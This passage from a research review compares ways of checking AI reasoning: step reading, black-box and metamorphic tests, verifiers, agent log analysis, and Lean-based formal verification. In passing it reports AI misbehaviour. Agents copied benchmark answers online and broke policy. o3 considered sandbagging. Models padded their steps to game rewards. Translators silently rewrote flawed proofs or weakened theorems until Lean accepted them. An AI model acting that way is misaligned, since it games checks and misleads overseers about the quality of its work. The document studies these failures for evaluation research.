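Reruns also require the outside world to be in the same state as before. Restoring the memory of the agent in the simulated company wouldn't restore the name of its chat account. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs.

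Another way to test a diagnosis is to see whether it helps with later tasks. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written guidance for an agent. Accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual analysis. This is good evidence that the diagnoses were useful, and it doesn't depend on anyone's step labels. But guidance can be useful even when the diagnosis identifies the wrong step.

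## Reading the steps compared with black-box testing

A developer can learn a lot about a model's faults from black-box testing, without reading any of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can run these tests too, even if the developer hides the chain of thought. The tests measure whether the model gets the answer right or completes the task, which is what users depend on. A plausible argument for a wrong answer doesn't affect the score. People in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted about half of the wrong answers they saw, but an answer key would have rejected all of them.

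The simplest black-box test scores each final answer once and averages the scores. The average doesn't show whether the model would get the same questions right again, or what makes it fail on the others. Testers can investigate both by running more tests.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill.

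The Google researchers ran every question six times and removed the models' reasoning before grading. They then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, so a single mistake in those 16 answers means the model fails the whole family.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
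| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. Even 16 correct answers out of 16 are weak evidence of reliability, since they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate on that family of problems is below about 17%.

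Repeated trials also show whether a model fails a question every time or only sometimes. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4% because it got nearly all of its failed questions wrong in every trial. A developer can reproduce and study these consistent failures. Averaged over the 18 models, though, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

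These scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. There is also no human figure for consistency, because people had one try each and never saw the variants. They answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

### Finding a fault by changing the input

Testing variants of a question can show which one causes errors. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced only 11 failures. A developer can see from this which variant to examine, but may not be able to tell which detail caused the failures, because several may differ between variants.

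In a metamorphic test, the tester alters an input in a way that should leave the answer the same or change it predictably, then compares the two outputs. This can expose an error without an answer key.

Suppose a model always makes the mistake from the cosine problem. Whenever an angle is still above 180° after the model has removed any full turns, it uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). A tester who can't see the reasoning could try four angles:

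| Angle | Full turn to remove? | Remainder above 180°? | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152° | No | No | 152 |
| 512° | Yes | No | 152 |
| 208° | No | Yes | 28 |
| 568° | Yes | Yes | 28 |

All four angles have the same cosine, so the answers should match. Adding a full turn makes no difference, but moving the remainder above 180° changes the answer. The tester can therefore trace the fault to how the model handles the second half of the circle. A tester who compared only 208° with 568° would get 28 both times and miss the fault.

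A test can also change the question in a way that should change the answer predictably. Adding 180° to an angle reverses the sign of its cosine, so the answer should change from n to 180 − n. The model gives 28 for 568°, so it would have to give 152 for 748° to pass, but it gives 28 again. The test fails even though 28 is the right answer for 748°. The failure shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one.

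By testing more angles, the tester could work out that the model subtracts 180° from the angle when it should subtract the angle from 360°. But a model that used a different false rule at the same step, that cosine repeats every 180°, would give the same answers for every angle, so no test could tell the two explanations apart. Reading the step would tell them apart immediately, provided that the model actually used the rule it wrote down.

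The tester has to run both versions repeatedly, as with reruns of agents, because real models' outputs vary from run to run. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a fault that appears only when two features occur together.

A wrong answer is sometimes a clue to its cause. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, changed one condition in each of many mathematics problems so that the obvious method for the original would give a known wrong answer. One school problem included a comparison with the distance Brian covers in seven days, and they changed the seven days to one. The old method still gives 35, which is now wrong. A model that answers 35 has probably kept the old method, although another mistake could give the same number.

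Testers can also vary the model's settings. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, the share of mathematical and algorithmic families it consistently passed fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. For questions about images, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. This suggests that many image failures come from misperceiving the picture, which more reasoning can't fix.

Reading the responses supported that explanation. A language model that examined the wrong answers attributed 73% of them to visual perception. It also found that in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the tested model reached the right result in its response and then gave a different final answer. The scores couldn't distinguish these failures from ones where the model couldn't do the procedure, which a developer would treat very differently. The researchers only spot-checked the language model's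 labels.

### Voting on answers or reading the solutions

The most direct comparisons come from systems that generate several solutions to a problem and choose one, because only the method of choosing changes. Majority voting picks the most common final answer without reading any steps, while a verifier reads and scores each solution.

An outcome verifier gives the whole solution one score, while a process verifier scores each step and combines the scores. As Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, an outcome verifier, despite its name, usually reads the full chain of thought, although its training labels cover only the final answer. Studies that compare the two verifiers are therefore comparing two ways of reading the solution. Of the three methods, only majority voting relies on the final answers alone.

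Early studies comparing feedback on outcomes with feedback on steps tested different uses of that feedback, so their results can both be true even though they seemed to conflict. According to Lee and colleagues, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that a model trained to write solutions reached about the same final-answer accuracy with either kind of feedback. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues, who released PRM800K, found that process verifiers did better than outcome verifiers at choosing among solutions already written.

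In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) provide one of the fairer comparisons. They retrained several verifiers on the same data and tested them on the same candidate solutions to 500 competition problems. Their own verifier, CRM, scores a solution by the estimated probability that none of its steps introduces an error.

| Method of choosing | Qwen 3B verifier, 8 candidates | Qwen 3B verifier, 128 candidates | Llama 8B verifier, 8 candidates | Llama 8B verifier, 128 candidates |
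|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (no verifier) | 46.2% | 44.8% | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| Outcome verifier | 51.6% | 49.2% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| Standard process verifier | 54.2% | 54.6% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| CRM | 53.0% | 56.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The outcome and process verifiers used the same base models and scored the same number of candidates, so they used roughly the same amount of computation. The process verifiers were better at choosing among the candidates, though with Llama and eight candidates the standard process verifier led by only 0.6 points, or three problems.

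Voting needed less computation because it used no verifier, but the table suggests that more computation wouldn't have helped it. With 128 candidates, voting scored lower than any verifier did with eight. At least one of the 128 candidates was right for 90.2% of the problems, so all the methods still missed many correct answers. The experiment measured how well each verifier chose a solution, so it doesn't show whether the process verifiers located the errors correctly.

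#### Outside mathematics

The advantage of scoring steps is much less reliable outside mathematics. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that a process verifier consistently beat an outcome verifier on competition mathematics but not on science questions or programming. The process verifier's training had included step labels only for mathematics.

Lee and colleagues trained verifiers on 14 subjects and found no general advantage to scoring each step. Verifiers that output only a number did about equally well whether they were trained on labels for final answers or for individual steps. Among verifiers that wrote out their checks first, the one trained on final-answer labels gave the most consistent gains of any verifier, while the one trained on step labels wasn't competitive.

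The researchers give two main reasons. The first is that a process verifier makes more judgements on a longer solution, so its errors accumulate, and a verifier that stops at the first mistake can't give credit for a later correction. The second is that the step labels were noisy because a language model had supplied them.

Both written-check verifiers used the same base models and checked each solution ten times, but they were trained on different amounts of data. The outcome version learned from about 172,000 written checks and the process version from about 94,000, because the researchers discarded any check that disagreed with the labels. For choosing answers outside mathematics, these results favour reading the whole solution and giving one verdict, but they don't measure how well either kind of verifier finds an error.

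#### Checking a summary of the steps

Long chains of thought contain abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had a language model reduce each chain to the steps that support its answer. They then used more than 40,000 expert annotations to train another model, the Outcome-based Process Verifier, to find the first error in a summary.

On a test set of 2,200 solutions, the verifier was right 83.1% of the time about whether a solution contained an error. It was right 71.9% of the time when it also had to name the exact step. Giving it the correct final answer raised these figures to 87.2% and 78.9%, so an answer key and a step checker can work well together. The answer key helped more with locating errors than with detecting them. On ProcessBench, which has easier errors, the answer key made little difference.

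The verifier also helped choose answers to problems from the 2025 AIME. With eight solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, majority voting scored 63.8%. Weighting the votes by how often each solution passed the verifier raised this to 68.0%. For four stronger models, the average gain was 2.3 points, less than one problem on a 30-problem exam.

The comparison did not use equal computation, because the verifier checked each solution 16 times, or 128 checks for every eight solutions. But voting over 64 solutions from the same DeepSeek model scored only about 66.6%, so extra samples alone didn't replace the checks. The summaries may also hide or introduce mistakes. In a sample of 50 solutions that the verifier had flagged in another dataset, two were sound but had poor summaries.

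#### A stronger reader

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from reading the steps or from the reader's ability. Small open models produced four solutions to each problem, and a stronger model checked them only when their answers differed. For each solution, the stronger model had to quote the facts the method relied on, check whether the method's conditions held and identify the first flawed step.

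This improved on majority voting by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on competition mathematics and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of harder exam problems. Across 2,918 problems, it corrected 148 wrong answers and changed four right answers to wrong ones. When the small models checked their own solutions with the same instructions, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points on all three sets.

The detailed checklist didn't explain the gain either. The same strong model scored 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points higher on the three sets when it read the candidates freely and picked one than when it used the checklist. The checklist produced labels for the kind of failure, but the researchers found these useful only on GSM8K. The experiment therefore supports having a stronger model read the solutions, but not making it report on each part.

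Checking the solutions took an extra 44%, 83% and 100% of the computation used to generate them, and voting didn't get the same extra computation. A stronger model might also do well by solving the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that, on one test of reasoning about videos, a verifier was more accurate and used less computation when it answered alone than when it chose among another model's candidates. On another video test, majority voting beat the verifier answering alone. Someone who wants only the best answer should therefore compare step reading with both voting and having the verifier solve the problem. Finding where the first solution went wrong still requires examining it.

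### Using only the first error in training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that rewards for steps give more information about the solution than rewards for final answers, but are easier for a model to exploit if the designers specify them badly.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to use that information without relying on exact step scores. When a solution failed, an existing process reward model located the first step that looked wrong. The training method then rewarded part of the solution before that step, but less than it rewarded a correct answer. The table compares the method's average accuracy on eight mathematics tests with that of two alternatives.

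| Starting model | Reward for final answer only | Final answer plus average step score | Final answer plus location of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

Adding average step scores made the results worse than using final answers alone, while using only the location of the first error improved them by one to two points. Each training step took about 1.1 times as long as with final-answer rewards, not counting the time to train the process reward model. The answer check had already detected the failures, so the step checker only added their locations. The better training results are indirect evidence that these locations were useful, but not that each one was right.

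The first version of the reward also had a loophole. Liu and colleagues identified steps by labels such as "Step 1", and the models learned to split their work into many small steps to earn more reward. The researchers reduced this by not rewarding the last part of the correct opening.

The paper also reports an experiment in which a model continued from the correct openings of its failed attempts. The model first tried each of 30 competition problems 32 times. On eight problems where every attempt failed, continuing from a correct opening eventually produced a right answer. But each opening got 32 new continuations, so a problem could receive up to about 1,000 extra attempts. The experiment didn't compare this with the same number of fresh attempts, so it doesn't show how much the openings helped.

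### What transcripts add to pass rates

Pass rates leave out more when an agent acts in the world, because two runs with the same score can have very different consequences. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. They then used language models to search transcripts from four of the benchmarks and checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

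Some agents found the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the research. Others used the wrong credit card to book a flight. An agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's card details can both score zero, so a developer wouldn't learn about the leak from the scores.

In the transcripts, Kapoor and colleagues also found a fault in the test itself. An agent supplied with TAU-bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service, had real test questions among its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and dropped the agent from their analysis.

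Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, later examined the same benchmark with 13 models. They used pass rates to decide where to look, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse. They then used language models to read the logs and judge whether each result should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked every flagged question.

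The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had reference answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the agents' average rate of succeeding five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that agents passed the faulty tasks consistently less than 2% of the time. That fits with the tasks being nearly impossible, but removing any tasks that agents usually fail would also raise the average. The case for the correction therefore depends on the faults the researchers found in the tasks.

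Reading the logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same rate of consistent success, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy about four times as often. The judges read the whole log, including messages and tool calls, so this result doesn't show how much reading the agents' private reasoning helped. Private reasoning can matter when the actions look harmless. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its answer alone would look like any other honest answer.

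A run can also pass its tests despite problems with the fix or with how the agent reached it. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 runs by coding agents and identified "lucky passes". These include partial fixes that passed because the tests didn't cover the rest, as well as correct fixes reached through repeated, disorganised attempts. The disorganised runs may predict trouble on other tasks, but their fixes work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of its tasks, but 18.7% of those passes were lucky. Ranking eight models by the quality of their successful runs changed the position of every one.

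None of these comparisons gave transcript reading and additional testing equal budgets. Reading transcripts improved detection of shortcuts, harmful actions and faulty tests. It often traced the problem to a task, a grader or a piece of surrounding software rather than to a particular reasoning step.

Critics object that models reading million-token logs are expensive and make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one defined behaviour is easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than extra runs. The first point is plausible, but it doesn't extend to finding the decisive mistake, since models that read whole Who&When records identified the exact step in fewer than a fifth of runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue for the second point but offer no measured comparison.

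Some testing errors can be found without running any agent. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four scoring errors found this way from public records. Three were on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers reproduced them and added notes to the site within five weeks. The paper also describes a legitimate correction to another benchmark's grading that moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Testers who check only final answers avoid being misled by a plausible explanation, but they can still get a plausible score from faulty grading code.

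## Reading the steps compared with formal verification

People can use formal proof to check a whole network, a model's answer or a single step of its reasoning. Checking steps also requires translating them from ordinary language into formal language, which can introduce or hide mistakes.

### Proofs about a network

A common property to prove about an image classifier is local robustness. A network that assigns an image x to class c is robust at x, for a small number ε, if it also assigns class c to every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. In symbols, whenever ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, the score f_c(x′) must be higher than f_j(x′) for every other class j. There are far too many such images to test one by one, so a verifier computes bounds that hold for all of them at once.

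Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its output is their sum, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit is between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. That bound is too loose because the units can't both be 1 for the same x. If the verifier splits the problem at x = 0, one unit is zero in each half, so the output is at most 1, which completes the proof.

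This method is called branch and bound. It can become very slow, because 30 units that might be on or off could require 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. Better bounds reduce the need to split. In the example, ReLU(x) is never more than (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which proves the property without splitting.

α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds like these with branch and bound, won the field's annual competition in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the rules and test problems. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one costs 150.

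One test network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the properties to be verified for it allowed a change to one pixel, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers in the competition, which are closer in design to language models, had only two or three layers. Their designers made them small and replaced a standard component because transformers are difficult to verify. These transformers classified only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A robustness proof would show that a small change doesn't alter the label, but the label could still be wrong.

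Rounding also complicates verification. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact reals, but computers use limited precision, so an input very close to the boundary may violate the property in one piece of software and satisfy it in another. The organisers now evaluate every counterexample in a fixed software environment, which makes the competition's results reproducible but doesn't show what would happen on other software.

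For now, network verification can't replace reading a language model's steps. The Llama model that Zhao and colleagues used for their attribution graphs has almost 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16. Even if verifiers could handle a network that large, someone would still have to specify what to prove. A small change to an image is easy to define with pixel values, but there is no comparable formula for sound reasoning on any question a user might type.

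### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested whether understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. The paper studied transformers with one attention layer that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

The most direct way to prove how accurate such a network is is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. But if someone discovers that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof could use that instead. It could check how much more strongly the network attends to each number than to each smaller one, which involves about 2,000 pairs, and separately bound the errors in the copying.

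*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation of a network into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A poor explanation leads to a weaker guarantee or a longer proof, so researchers can use both to grade the explanation. This would be valuable for research on faithfulness, where the grades often come from people who have read only the text.

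The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never fits a network perfectly, and a worst-case proof has to cover the case where all the remaining errors push in the same harmful direction. If ten errors each shift a score up or down by 0.1 at random, together they typically shift it by about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 1.0. In a larger network, such allowances could make the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues tested the method only on a toy task and report that their proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

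### Proofs of the answer

If someone can state an answer in Lean, a Lean proof of it is a better reason to trust the answer than any reading of the model's steps. Nobody has to follow the proof, even if it is millions of lines long, because Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks it mechanically.

The same approach works for programs and algorithms. In one current project on fast multiplication, the formal statement is that there is a machine that correctly multiplies numbers of any length n and, for large enough n, does so within a stated number of steps.

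A user still has to confirm that the kernel checked the whole proof. Lean lets users leave gaps, marked "sorry", and add their own axioms, so a file can compile without proving its theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a search command report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem in the normal way. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and a user can guard against similar bugs by running an independent proof checker.

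As with the cosine problem, a proof about the answer doesn't show where the model's argument went wrong. Failing to find a proof shows even less, because the answer may be false or the model may not be good enough at proving things.

### Translating each step for a solver

In *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), a language model tries to translate each step of a chain of thought into a logical formula, and an automatic solver called Z3 checks the formula against what the chain has already established. If the formula follows, the step passes. If the two conflict, VeriCoT reports a contradiction. Otherwise, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense, and the solver tries again. VeriCoT labels a step ungrounded if it still doesn't follow, and untranslatable if the model can't express it in logic.

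In VeriCoT's example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The source text contains the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so it follows that Charlie qualifies.

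If the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", it would be consistent with the added premise, because "at most 18" and "at most 15" can both be true. Feng and colleagues write that the two would contradict each other. With the premises as written, the solver should find that the step doesn't follow, which makes it ungrounded. VeriCoT would also need a lower limit on Charlie's age to find a contradiction. A solver can therefore correctly reject a step while the explanation of the error depends on which premises the language model supplied.

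Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the translation. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Subject | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
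| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On logic puzzles, passing is good evidence that the answer is right. In biomedicine and tax law, most chains fail, and their answers are nearly as accurate as those of chains that pass, so a failure is very weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Some of the rejected chains may contain real gaps, because a bad argument can lead to a right answer. These results don't show how often that happens, because they measure the accuracy of the answers and not of the flagged steps.

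When the model revised its reasoning using VeriCoT's error reports, the pass rate on logic puzzles rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but overall accuracy on them fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. Accuracy in the other two subjects rose by about one point. The model had mostly learned from the reports how to write reasoning that would pass VeriCoT's checks.

### Students' proofs checked in Lean

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tested step formalisation on proofs that undergraduates in a linear algebra course wrote in ordinary mathematical language. LeanSide splits each proof into small claims, translates each claim into a Lean statement and has a language model try to prove it. It then translates Lean's response back into plain language.

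Experts judged 137 proofs from 23 study sessions. Of the 56 they judged fully correct, LeanSide marked 11 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, so it accepted only 73% of them. It rarely accepted a flawed or incomplete proof.

These false alarms arose even though LeanSide rejected only 40 of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, or about 4%. The proofs averaged eight or nine steps, so a 4% false alarm rate per step would flag about 29% of correct proofs if the mistakes were independent. The actual figure was 20%, perhaps because the mistakes clustered in the same proofs.

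When LeanSide failed to produce a Lean proof, the student wasn't necessarily wrong, and Lean's own checking wasn't at fault. To respond quickly, LeanSide used a fast language model with a library of lemmas (small supporting results) built around the expected solutions, and it often couldn't prove steps from an unusual approach. Proofs were also missing because students left out details that a human reader would assume, such as the dimensions of a matrix.

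The translation was much less reliable when the student had made a mistake. Experts judged it unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 wrong ones (19%). In 12 cases, a small slip had made the step impossible to write as a valid Lean statement. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix, so the dimensions no longer match. LeanSide revises its translation until Lean accepts the statement, so it corrected the slip, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

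LeanSide was also better at locating errors than explaining them. Only 61 of its 97 error messages about individual steps described what was wrong. Lean often reported a low-level detail it couldn't prove when the student had made a broader mistake. The researchers withheld the student's text from the model that wrote the messages so they could test how useful Lean's errors were by themselves.

Showing students how the system had interpreted each step helped with the translation problem. Their judgements of whether an interpretation was faithful matched the experts' on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones. So people who don't know Lean can catch many mistranslations, at least in their own work. Users checking a model's reasoning might find this harder, because they don't know the intended meaning of each step.

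### Using Lean to train a plain-language checker

Formal verification can also produce training labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs that paired each sentence with matching Lean code. The models got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes stayed in the proofs. The researchers treated the first piece of code that failed as the first error, and labelled that step and every later one incorrect. A checker trained on these labels reads only the ordinary text.

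Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model read Lean's error message and classified the failure. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 that Lean had passed, but found no error in 20 of the 47 that had failed.

The researchers removed every proof whose first failure looked like a problem with the Lean code, which left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. But even in the two largest categories of mathematical error, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Some of those judgements may be wrong, since language models often overlook missing justifications, but many of the error labels are probably wrong too.

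Training on the labels still helped. The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after the same number of training updates. Each test has its own scoring method, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Before training | Trained on human labels (PRM800K) | Trained on Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
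| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the gain on Hard2Verify is more convincing. The human labels worked better on ProcessBench, where the solutions are short and resemble those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a checker on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

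The checker was only slightly better than random choice at selecting proofs. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad-level problem, it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model with no special training for the task, scored 86.0 on Hard2Verify and 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench. The trained checker no longer uses Lean, so its verdicts have no formal guarantee and can be wrong, like those of any other model that reads the text.

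### A false step that became a correct proof

Translating a whole proof is riskier than translating one step at a time, because the translator has more freedom to change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, which is true. Their deliberately bad proof factorises the polynomial as

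p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and concludes that p(x) can't be negative because both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is false. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1. The second claim is false as well, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square can't be negative and x + 1 is at least zero on the stated range.

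Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write the bad proof in Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted. This confirms the theorem but not the original argument.

Lean could have caught the error if the model had translated the false factorisation, x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every real x, as a separate statement. The two sides differ at x = 0, so a person who checked that value would find the same mistake in seconds. The error went unnoticed because the model had to produce a proof that compiled, and a faithful translation of a false argument can't compile.

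Many systems that use AI to translate proofs into a formal language (autoformalisation) keep revising their output until Lean accepts it. If the original proof is wrong, Lean will accept the output only if the system has changed the argument. LeanSide corrected students' slips for the same reason.

A correct argument can also change when it is translated into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a proof that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative for a symmetric matrix A. The original proof changed coordinates to make the matrix diagonal. The Lean version skipped that step and showed directly that the trace is a sum of squares. Both arguments work, but checking the Lean version does not check the original. The researchers report similar differences between OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version.

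### What no translator can always decide

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate mathematical texts faithfully whenever that is possible and always recognise when it is not. Their argument uses a textbook that lists whole-number-coefficient polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, …. For some e, the book defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and states that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

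If the equation has a solution for every n, then n_e and r_e don't exist, and the remark isn't about anything. A translator that is always right would therefore have to determine whether n_e exists, even though the identity holds for any number and looks trivial to translate.

No program can work this out for every e once k is at least 9. The proof uses the fact that polynomial equations can encode computer programs. For suitable polynomials, the equation has a solution exactly when program e eventually stops on input n, so n_e exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Deciding this in general is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program stops on a given input), which Turing proved no program can solve in general. Adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" makes the problem harder still, with no upper limit.

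The theorem applies to a translator that must give a correct verdict on every possible case. Faithful translation of a particular text may still be possible, and a practical system can leave uncertain cases without a verdict. Similarly, programmers can often prove that the program they are writing stops, even though no general method can decide this for every program.

A human translator and someone who reads the proof without translating it both face the same limit. But a reader can ask the author to prove that n_e exists before using it, and a formal system can impose much the same requirement. In Lean's library, the function Nat.find returns the smallest number with some property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists.

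Lean also has functions that don't require such a proof, which is a danger in practice. One of them, sInf, returns the smallest number in a set, or 0 if the set is empty. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, setting x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 gives zero for every n, so n_e doesn't exist. If the translation uses sInf, Lean sets n_e to 0 and r_e to 1, and accepts the identity. A human reviewer could notice this particular mistake without solving any undecidable problem.

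Undecidability doesn't explain the false factorisation either, because the translator could have represented it faithfully but had no incentive to. The theorem is a good reason not to promise a perfect automatic translator, but we can't infer from it how often real translators make mistakes.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In the polynomial example, the translation changed the argument but kept the theorem's meaning. If the translation changes the theorem itself, even the answer is no longer verified. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates this with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a and b that are at least 0. If an AI adds the stronger condition that both numbers are at least 1, the result is still true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it doesn't cover cases such as a = ¼ and b = 1.

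Mistakes can also come from the way Lean reads ordinary notation. In one session, an AI wrote 12 to the power 1/7, which is about 1.43. Lean treated 1/7 as division of whole numbers, rounded it down to 0 and evaluated the expression as 1.

Mickus and Petkevičius give each theorem two scores, one for how completely Lean has checked its proof and one for whether the formal statement matches the original claim. They scored the fast multiplication project, which had ten main targets on a shared platform. The platform labeled 87.9% of the project's 289 separate entries "Proved". Five of the ten targets had that label, but only three of their proofs established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants.

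The researchers also had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash work on one of the open targets. It produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted, but none brought the target closer to a proof, and two used the wrong structure for the project's data. Someone who counted only the theorems might have thought the work was going well.

One person judged whether the statements matched, and the researchers relied on the platform's own checks of the proofs. The audit also covers a single project, so three out of five isn't an estimate of how often a "Proved" label can be trusted elsewhere.

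The audit does show how formal proof can reduce reading. Once Lean has checked a complete proof, a reviewer needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because an odd intermediate lemma can't make the theorem false. Reviewers took this approach with November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines of Lean. A reviewer of an ordinary proof has to read every step, since any unread step could contain an error.

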